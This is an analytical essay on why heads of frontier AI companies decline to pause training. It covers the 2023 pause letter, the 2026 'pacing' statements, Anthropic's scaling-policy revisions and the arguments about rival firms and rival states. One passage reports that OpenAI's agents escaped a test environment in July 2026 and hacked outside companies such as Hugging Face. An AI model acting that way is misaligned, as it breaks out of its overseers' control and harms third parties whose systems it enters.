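# Why the heads of frontier AI companies say they will not pause

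## What counts as refusing a pause, and what reasons can be given?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, a US senator and many of the industry's employees have pressed the heads of the leading AI companies to stop building more powerful systems, or at least to slow down. The heads have mostly declined to stop. They usually say that somebody less careful would carry on and take the lead. In September 2026, several of them endorsed slowing down under certain conditions, but not stopping. Whether that counts as refusing depends on which request is meant, because the requests have differed considerably.

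### The companies and the people who run them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which he and others founded in 2021 after quitting OpenAI. Elon Musk founded xAI and heads it as part of SpaceX.

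Google DeepMind needs more care because its leadership changed during the period discussed here. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, was its chief executive until 5 August 2026, when *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reorganisation. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab as senior vice president, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis was therefore no longer running the lab when he made his September statements, though he was still its chair.

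*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) sets out the views of other executives in the debate, including Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia. Huang's situation is a little different, since Nvidia's main business is selling the chips on which the others train their models.

### Pausing alone, pausing together, and pacing

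A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Models already in use stay in use. A single company or country can pause unilaterally, whatever the others do. In a joint pause, several stop together, each on condition that the others keep to it.

A pause by one lab requires far less than a joint pause. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared the two in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is. A meaningful joint pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the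 pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Pacing is weaker than either. It means slowing the growth of model capabilities without halting training, so a leader who endorses it has not agreed to a pause of any kind. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman has made the same point. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), called "pacing" the "more anodyne term" on which all the frontier companies had converged.

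A leader who declines to stop alone has not necessarily refused to stop if others do. He may be making a conditional offer, a statement that he would stop or slow down if named others did so too. Anthropic made one in the June essay, writing that if systems for checking existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The words "we expect that we would" make this a forecast about the company's own behaviour, and it depends on verification systems that nobody had yet built.

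Some conduct falls between these categories. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Altman said the firm had stopped training the model involved, as Semafor reported. But OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a new model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Stopping one model after an accident is a real but narrow halt, and it can leave the company's overall progress hardly slowed. Holding back a finished product is narrower still, since training can continue.

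### What people asked for, and when

The first prominent request came on 22 March 2023, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signers wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signers agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

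The pause FLI requested was more limited than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that general research and the use of systems already on the market could continue, and that a threshold of computing power could determine which training runs had to stop. It also responds to the concern that other countries would catch up, arguing that six months was too short for that. It offers much less on verification, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would check compliance.

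More than 30,000 people signed the letter within a year, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). Musk, then head of Twitter, was among them, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the fact that no lab could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the outcome, which is equally what one would expect if the labs' leaders thought the letter was mistaken or that they would lose too much by pausing.

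In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. But the requests that the companies' heads answered came in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. A week later staff of several frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier".

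The open letter had 1,224 signers at first. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints the text and a rough count by company. About one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, compared with one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind. Meta's chief scientist signed, but SpaceX was conspicuously absent. Amodei himself signed. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language.

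The staff's request was very different from the one made in 2023. They asked the US government, not the companies, to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A chief executive could sign this request without changing any training runs. His signature shows that he wants the option of a coordinated slowdown, but not that he would use it.

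In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, telling them to stop building machines that humans cannot control. According to Axios, he cited earlier statements by each company that it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control safely.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him and dates the announcement to Tuesday 8 September, while Nolan's report dates it to the Monday. Coxon urged other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

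Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman early that afternoon and Hassabis in the evening. Berkowitz found Musk's agreement surprising because Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his signature on the 2023 letter. Within days Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the idea.

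### Eight kinds of reason

A leader can give at least eight kinds of reasons for declining a pause, and not all of them apply to the same kind of pause.

| Reason | What the speaker claims | Against stopping alone? | Against stopping together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | A competitor, probably a less careful one, would take the lead | Yes | Only if a serious competitor stays out |
| Rival state | Another country, usually China, would take the lead | Yes | Only if that country stays out |
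| Unverifiable compliance | Nobody could tell whether the others had really stopped | No | Yes |
| Law | The law forbids competitors to agree on a halt | No | Yes, unless government permits or requires it |
| Money | A halt would cost the company too much | Yes | Yes, though rivals would not gain the lost customers |
| Lost benefits | People would wait longer for cures, growth or protection | Weakly, since rivals would supply much of this | Yes |
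| No need | Each company can ensure the safety of its own models | Yes | Yes |
| No use for the time | A delay would not make AI any safer | Yes | Yes |

The rival-company, rival-state and unverifiable-compliance reasons are the distrust reasons, because they depend on what others would do. The other five could hold even if every competitor kept its promises.

If a leader's only worry is that a rival would overtake him, he has no objection to a pause that binds the rival as well, and his reason for refusing to pause alone is almost an argument for pausing together. But a joint pause is hard to verify. Favaro and Clark argue that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that every lab would be strongly tempted to cheat in secret, since the one that kept training could come out ahead. A promise that nobody can check leaves each company about as exposed as it was before.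 So a leader can consistently refuse to pause alone because of his rivals and refuse a joint pause because he cannot see what they are doing. Together, these reasons rule out any pause until somebody builds a means of verification, so a request for such tools, like the one the staff made in July, has more substance than it may seem to.

Whether a pause counts as joint also depends on who takes part. If all the American companies paused and no Chinese company did, the pause would be joint among American companies but unilateral for the United States. Competition from rival companies would then largely cease to be a reason against pausing, but competition from rival states would remain as strong a reason as before.

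The legal reason is easy to misapply. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against collusion, concerns agreements between competitors, and a lab that stops on its own has made no agreement. So even if the law prevents joint pauses, it gives no company a reason to keep training.

Unlike distrust, the objection that a pause would lose benefits is strongest when every company stops, because if only one stops, the public still gets most of the new medicines and software from its rivals. One version of this objection overlaps with distrust, however. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences "against the dangers posed by other AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On this view, the benefit lost in a pause would be protection, which is needed partly because of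 what other developers might build. Pachocki added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

In a September post, Zuckerberg argued that a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary because companies already face "significant liability" for harm, and every lab has both the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). A company could accept this argument and still slow down by itself. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months, and wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." By this reasoning, there is no point in offering to pause only if others do. Zuckerberg is the frontier company head most openly opposed to coordination, yet his post did not cite distrust of anyone as a reason.

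The claim that the time would be useless is the only one of the eight that more or less stops applying as models improve. Amodei says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but he no longer thinks this reason holds. The signers of the 2023 letter would presumably have answered that safety protocols and new regulators take time to build, regardless of what the models can do.

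Some of what leaders say does not fit the scheme. In July Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". This could count as an argument about lost benefits, but it is at least as much about who would hold power.

### Sincere, correct and decisive reasons

Suppose a chief executive says that he cannot stop because a less careful rival would take the lead. Whether he believes this, whether it is true, and whether it is his actual reason for continuing are three separate questions. People arguing about this in public often treat them as one, although almost any combination of answers is possible.

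A company can sincerely give a reason that is wrong. Felstead observes that each frontier lab might believe itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. All of them could believe this in good faith, but at most one could be right. A company can also give a correct reason without caring about it. For example, a company interested only in revenue might still be right that its rivals would overtake it.

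The hardest question is what motivates the speaker. A natural test is whether he would stop if the reason he gives disappeared and everything else stayed the same. If he would, the reason was decisive. But people often have more than one sufficient reason. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said after Coxon's resignation that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Either might be enough to keep a company going without the other. In that case neither reason passes the test by itself, and a leader who cites only one is not lying, though he is probably giving the more flattering part of the truth.

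Evidence on one of these questions does not necessarily apply to the others. Coxon wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, their public statements understate how dangerous they think the technology is. But that would not establish whether they sincerely believe a rival would be worse, let alone whether that belief is why they keep building.

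David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a blunter test on the night of 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for pacing was either "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour, or an election-season stunt. But declining the dare tells us little about a leader's sincerity, because someone who really believed that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a worse developer would also decline. If a stated obstacle went away, for example because a rival agreed to stop or a government permitted an agreement, we would learn more from whether the leader slowed down or found another reason not to.

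## Why do leaders say they cannot stop alone?

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument that pausing alone lets rivals win. The document replaced a policy in which the company had promised to pause. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones. In that case, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

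This is a reason to carry on only if other developers are able and willing to continue, they are less careful than the company that would stop, and that company would do more good at the frontier than by dropping out. Leaders rarely state all these conditions, but some have promised to stop or wait if one of them fails. Those promises show fairly precisely when these leaders think the argument applies.

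### Anthropic's founding case

Anthropic's founders thought AI was dangerous and started a company to build it, so they have needed some version of the argument from the beginning. The company usually describes its existence as a bet, as it did in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

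Amodei (2026) has since given a somewhat different account of the original plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic would build the technology carefully and so pull the rest of the industry along, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published, and would have to match its practices to compete for staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He denies that the plan meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

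The two accounts differ on how far Anthropic could slow down. Under the first, it has to hold its place because somebody worse would otherwise have it. The second requires only that it be prominent enough for competitors, recruits and customers to care what it does. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. A company that relied only on the second account could therefore fall back a little, but Amodei doesn't estimate how far it could fall before its example stopped mattering.

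### The promise to pause

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, Anthropic promised to pause or delay new models under certain conditions, which the rival-wins argument would seem to rule out. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, then its newest model, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each level required safeguards, and Anthropic (2023) wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build such models exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards.

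Anthropic also described how a pause would begin and end. It would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a safety margin of about six times. If a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious. Otherwise, it first had to define the next level and put the required security in place. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

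The policy made almost no allowance for rivals. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that it should not measure its own risk against that of other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy did have an emergency exception, but an ordinary competitor with a better model would not have triggered it. It applied only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

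In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company had been more guarded when it announced the policy, calling the commitments "our current best guess" and explaining that the board could change them.

### How Anthropic withdrew it

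In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic still promised to pause training if it could not secure a sufficiently capable model. But if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

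By 2025, Anthropic could cite another company's dangerous model as an excuse for its own, which is close to the opposite of its position in the 2023 footnote. Reports of the change focused on February 2026, but Anthropic had accepted the main idea at least nine months earlier.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless from what it recommended for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explaining to TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

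Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up the promise before it had fallen behind by keeping it. The timing is defensible, since waiting until the promise put the company at a disadvantage would have looked much worse. But it means the rewrite is based on a forecast about competitors.

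In place of the old promise, Anthropic listed in an appendix what it would do in particular competitive situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
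- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

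By "highly capable" Anthropic meant, among other things, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

The argument that a careless rival would take the lead fails in the first two situations, because either no rival is close enough or all the close ones are careful. Anthropic does not promise to delay when several companies are roughly level and one of them is careless, which is the situation the argument is about. Uncertainty also favours carrying on, because Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

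Anthropic did attach conditions to using the argument. If it judges that the industry's systems pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs in a risk report and explain what good its continued development would do. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults about the policy, must both approve the report.

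### The reasons behind version 3

Anthropic (2026) gave a broader explanation when it announced the new policy. It said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also said that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report from RAND, a research institute, that described protecting models from theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

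None of these reasons is quite the argument that a rival would win if the company paused. Under Anthropic's old policy, safeguards that took too long to build would have meant a long pause, and the company had said it would prepare for one. The difficulty of building them explains why the promise had become burdensome. To justify not accepting that burden, Anthropic still has to argue that others would carry on without it.

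Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views, he writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would cross the thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

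He thinks such a slowdown might be worth it if the rest of the field behaved similarly, but he does not find that plausible and does not see the race as a coordination problem at all. It might also be worth it if stopping alarmed the world into acting, but he thinks a company that stopped on the evidence available would probably seem to be crying wolf. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the danger they guard against was small. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

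Karnofsky acknowledges that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might someday be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics. He wrote this five months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Such an incident presumably makes a lone pause easier to explain to outsiders, so that part of his case against pausing alone may have weakened, though the part about competitors has not.

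Critics have mostly disputed whether Anthropic was entitled to change its mind. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had never said that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also pointed out that METR, the evaluation group he developed the idea of such policies with, had suggested an escape clause in 2023. The clause would let a developer keep scaling if its competitors had made the risk unacceptably high, provided it had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe.

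That shows what the designers of such policies intended, but Anthropic's first version had no such clause for ordinary competitors, only the exception for an emergency, so the critics are right about the text. Karnofsky himself accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic should not have made a commitment it was not ready to keep, but credited it for admitting this openly and early. The Centre for the Governance of AI reached a similar verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would make Anthropic's forecast about careless competitors more accurate.

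Anthropic has kept the argument since then. In April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats almost word for word the passage about the weakest developers setting the pace. Anthropic still listed that version as the latest on 2 December.

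*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both measures are unilateral and fall well short of a halt to training. They suggest that Anthropic does not think every delay hands the lead to somebody worse, but it remains unclear how long a delay would have to be to do so.

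### OpenAI's charter and its clause about rivals

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains a version of the argument and an exception to it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a good influence on AGI's effects, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

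OpenAI's promise to help a rival applies when the rival is careful, which is when a developer has least reason to fear losing. The rival must also be close to success, and OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to be worked out case by case and did not name anyone else to judge whether a project shared its values or took safety seriously. Keeping the promise would end a race between two developers and perhaps give the winner time to be careful, but it would not produce a pause, since OpenAI's staff would be helping the leading project to finish.

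Altman made a more general argument in May 2023, in an essay on the governance of superintelligence written with his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They argued that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more people were trying. Stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail. Altman had made a simpler version of the argument to Musk in a private email in 2015, before they founded OpenAI. The 2023 version applies even if no particular competitor is reckless, because it assumes only that there are too many of them to stop.

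In April 2025, OpenAI wrote the concern about competitors into its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards its most capable models need. Under the revised policy, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they were.

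OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which let Anthropic act when a rival was only about to cross a threshold and set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum is relative. The company can't be the least careful developer, but it can lower its safeguards as the least careful developer does, provided it stays somewhat more careful. The clause is also mainly about the safeguards a model needs before release, so OpenAI is mainly refusing to be held to a stricter standard than its competitors for very long, rather than refusing to pause.

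### Why Musk joined the race

Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 and announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. He had already incorporated the company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter.

Musk explained himself in a Fox News interview that April. He said Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough, and he complained that OpenAI, which he had helped found as a nonprofit, had become a closed and profit-seeking ally of Microsoft. He wanted to create a third option, an AI that sought the truth above all and tried to understand the universe. He thought such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. In July, in a live discussion on Twitter to introduce xAI, he said he would pause the development of digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not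 seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way.

Musk made the rival-wins argument, but his reason for preferring his own company was unusual. Anthropic says it would be the better company to have at the frontier because it takes more precautions. Musk claimed that his AI would be safer because of what it cared about, so he could think a competitor was building the wrong kind of AI even if it took every precaution on Anthropic's list.

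By June 2025 he had a simpler reason. He told an audience of young founders that he had dragged his feet on AI for years, then realised that it would happen whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This reason doesn't depend on a rival being careless. If the technology would arrive at the same time without him, his joining does no harm, but it doesn't obviously do any good either.

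The timing has led some people to suspect that Musk wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. The letter would have allowed that, since a new company could have spent the six months building its first model, up to the level of GPT-4. The first model from Musk's company, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. But Musk might have done the same things in the same order if he sincerely wanted a pause and did not expect one, and his July explanation is consistent with that.

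### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google's leaders have made the argument more mildly, usually while also appealing to government. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, discussed the 2023 letter on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* within days of its publication. He thought its concerns deserved a hearing, but when a host suggested that he could email his engineers and tell them to take six months off, he questioned what that would achieve if others did not do the same, and said that an effective pause would need governments. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its safety framework that its measures would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection, and that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

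A year later, Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis, who was still running the lab, and Amodei had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Kaplan gave a similar reason when he explained why a promise to stop alone would be unwise, but a leader who says that regulators must act first also says, at least in outline, what would change his mind.

Meta's leaders have not made the argument in this form. Zuckerberg's September argument, that each company can keep its own models safe, would hold even if Meta had no competitors. Meta came closest in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, where it said it would stop developing a model of "critical" risk but reserved that label for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A dangerous model might not count if people could already do the same things with another developer's model. This resembles the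 point in Anthropic's 2025 footnote that a company is responsible only for the risk it adds, but Meta never claimed that a worse developer would take its place.

### The replies to the 2023 letter

Pichai's doubt about what others would do was not a typical reply to the letter at the time. Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. At a Senate hearing in May, he said that the letter's framing was wrong and that the focus should be on audits and safety standards that a model had to pass. OpenAI had already waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. He was not sure what everyone would do after a six-month pause, or whether they would then have to pause for another six. Yann LeCun, then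 Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the letter's premise. He thought that superhuman AI was a long way off and that governments should regulate products, not research.

Amodei later judged the letter much as Altman did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to align a dangerous model would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says that today's models provide plenty of useful information about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

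This reason is independent of the argument that a rival would win. If every developer in the world had verifiably stopped in March 2023, no company could have overtaken another, but Altman would still have wondered what to do when the six months ended, and Amodei would still have thought the models too weak to learn from. Conversely, a company that knew exactly how to use a pause could still fear losing its place during it.

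Amodei wrote his essay three and a half years after the event, so it is better evidence of how he now explains his position than of what decided it in 2023. The first Responsible Scaling Policy gives his explanation some support, though. In it, Anthropic promised to stop once its models became dangerous enough, and said it would spend the pause on security and the other measures needed to resume safely. That fits someone who thought a pause would be useful later but not yet. It fits much less well with a belief that stopping alone only helps worse developers, because in September 2023 the company was prepared to stop alone.

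Amodei still opposes a pause. In his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what others would do, and it concerns governments rather than less careful companies.

He adds in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Rivals would presumably keep building it and, by the reasoning of February 2026, would set the pace. So the promise makes sense only if a company that cannot make AI safe does no good by staying at the frontier.

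## What do leaders say when asked to stop together?

Some company heads have come close to saying that they would pause if their rivals did too, though their conditions differ widely. In September 2026 several of them endorsed pacing together, a much weaker step than a pause. Zuckerberg and Huang object most firmly to acting together, and their objections are not based on what rivals would do.

### Offers to stop if everyone does

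In September 2025, the campaigner Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. The company gave reporters a general statement about the importance of safety that did not address this condition. Protesters made similar requests to company heads in 2026.

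If a leader's only reason for continuing is that a rival would otherwise win, he should find it easy to promise to stop if everyone else does. He can carry on until all the others agree to stop, so no rival can take advantage of him. He might still avoid making the promise because investors could dislike it or a lawyer could worry about how it would sound to a competition regulator. He might also worry that the other companies would one day agree, but that is different from worrying about being overtaken.

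Hassabis came closer to making the promise in January 2026, when he was still DeepMind's chief executive. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The condition is very strict, because a single company or government could prevent it from being met. He also agreed only to advocate a pause, not to carry one out.

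Even so, Hassabis's answer at Davos goes further than his view of the 2023 letter. He has said he did not sign the letter because a six-month moratorium would not have helped unless the whole world paused, including China, and because he could not see who would monitor it. He also thought a pause might make things worse. During a ten-year moratorium, he said, chips and data centres would go on improving, and when it ended a teenage programmer might have the power of a data centre at home. At Davos he was asked to suppose that everyone had joined, which set aside the first two objections. The objection about chips would still apply even if everyone kept their word, unless the pause also covered hardware or was too short for the improvement to matter.

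Amodei and Hassabis also appeared together at Davos in a session called "The Day After AGI" (the World Economic Forum published a transcript). Hassabis thought human-level AI was five to ten years away. He said a slightly slower pace than that might be good, so that society could get things right, but that it would need coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything in perhaps one or two years. He said he preferred Hassabis's forecast and raised the question of why they couldn't slow down to match it.

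The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said they could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed down. The delay he was wishing for, from his own forecast to Hassabis's, was at least three years, compared with the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his September essay.

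He then said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to its adversaries, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". At Davos, at least, Amodei treated foreign states as the obstacle rather than his closest commercial rival, which fits awkwardly with the usual argument about rival companies. A month later Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and Kaplan justified this by citing competitors who were "blazing ahead". The two statements are compatible if Kaplan meant companies other than Google DeepMind, or if Amodei thought an agreement was possible but not yet made.

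The executives say they would stop if the others did, which describes what game theorists call an assurance game. Transformer called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, so he would not stop even if they did. In an assurance game, stopping together is stable once everyone expects it, and the players mainly lack a way to reassure one another. That is much more hopeful, but a leader's statements don't show which game he is in, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also want his rivals to believe that he will stop.

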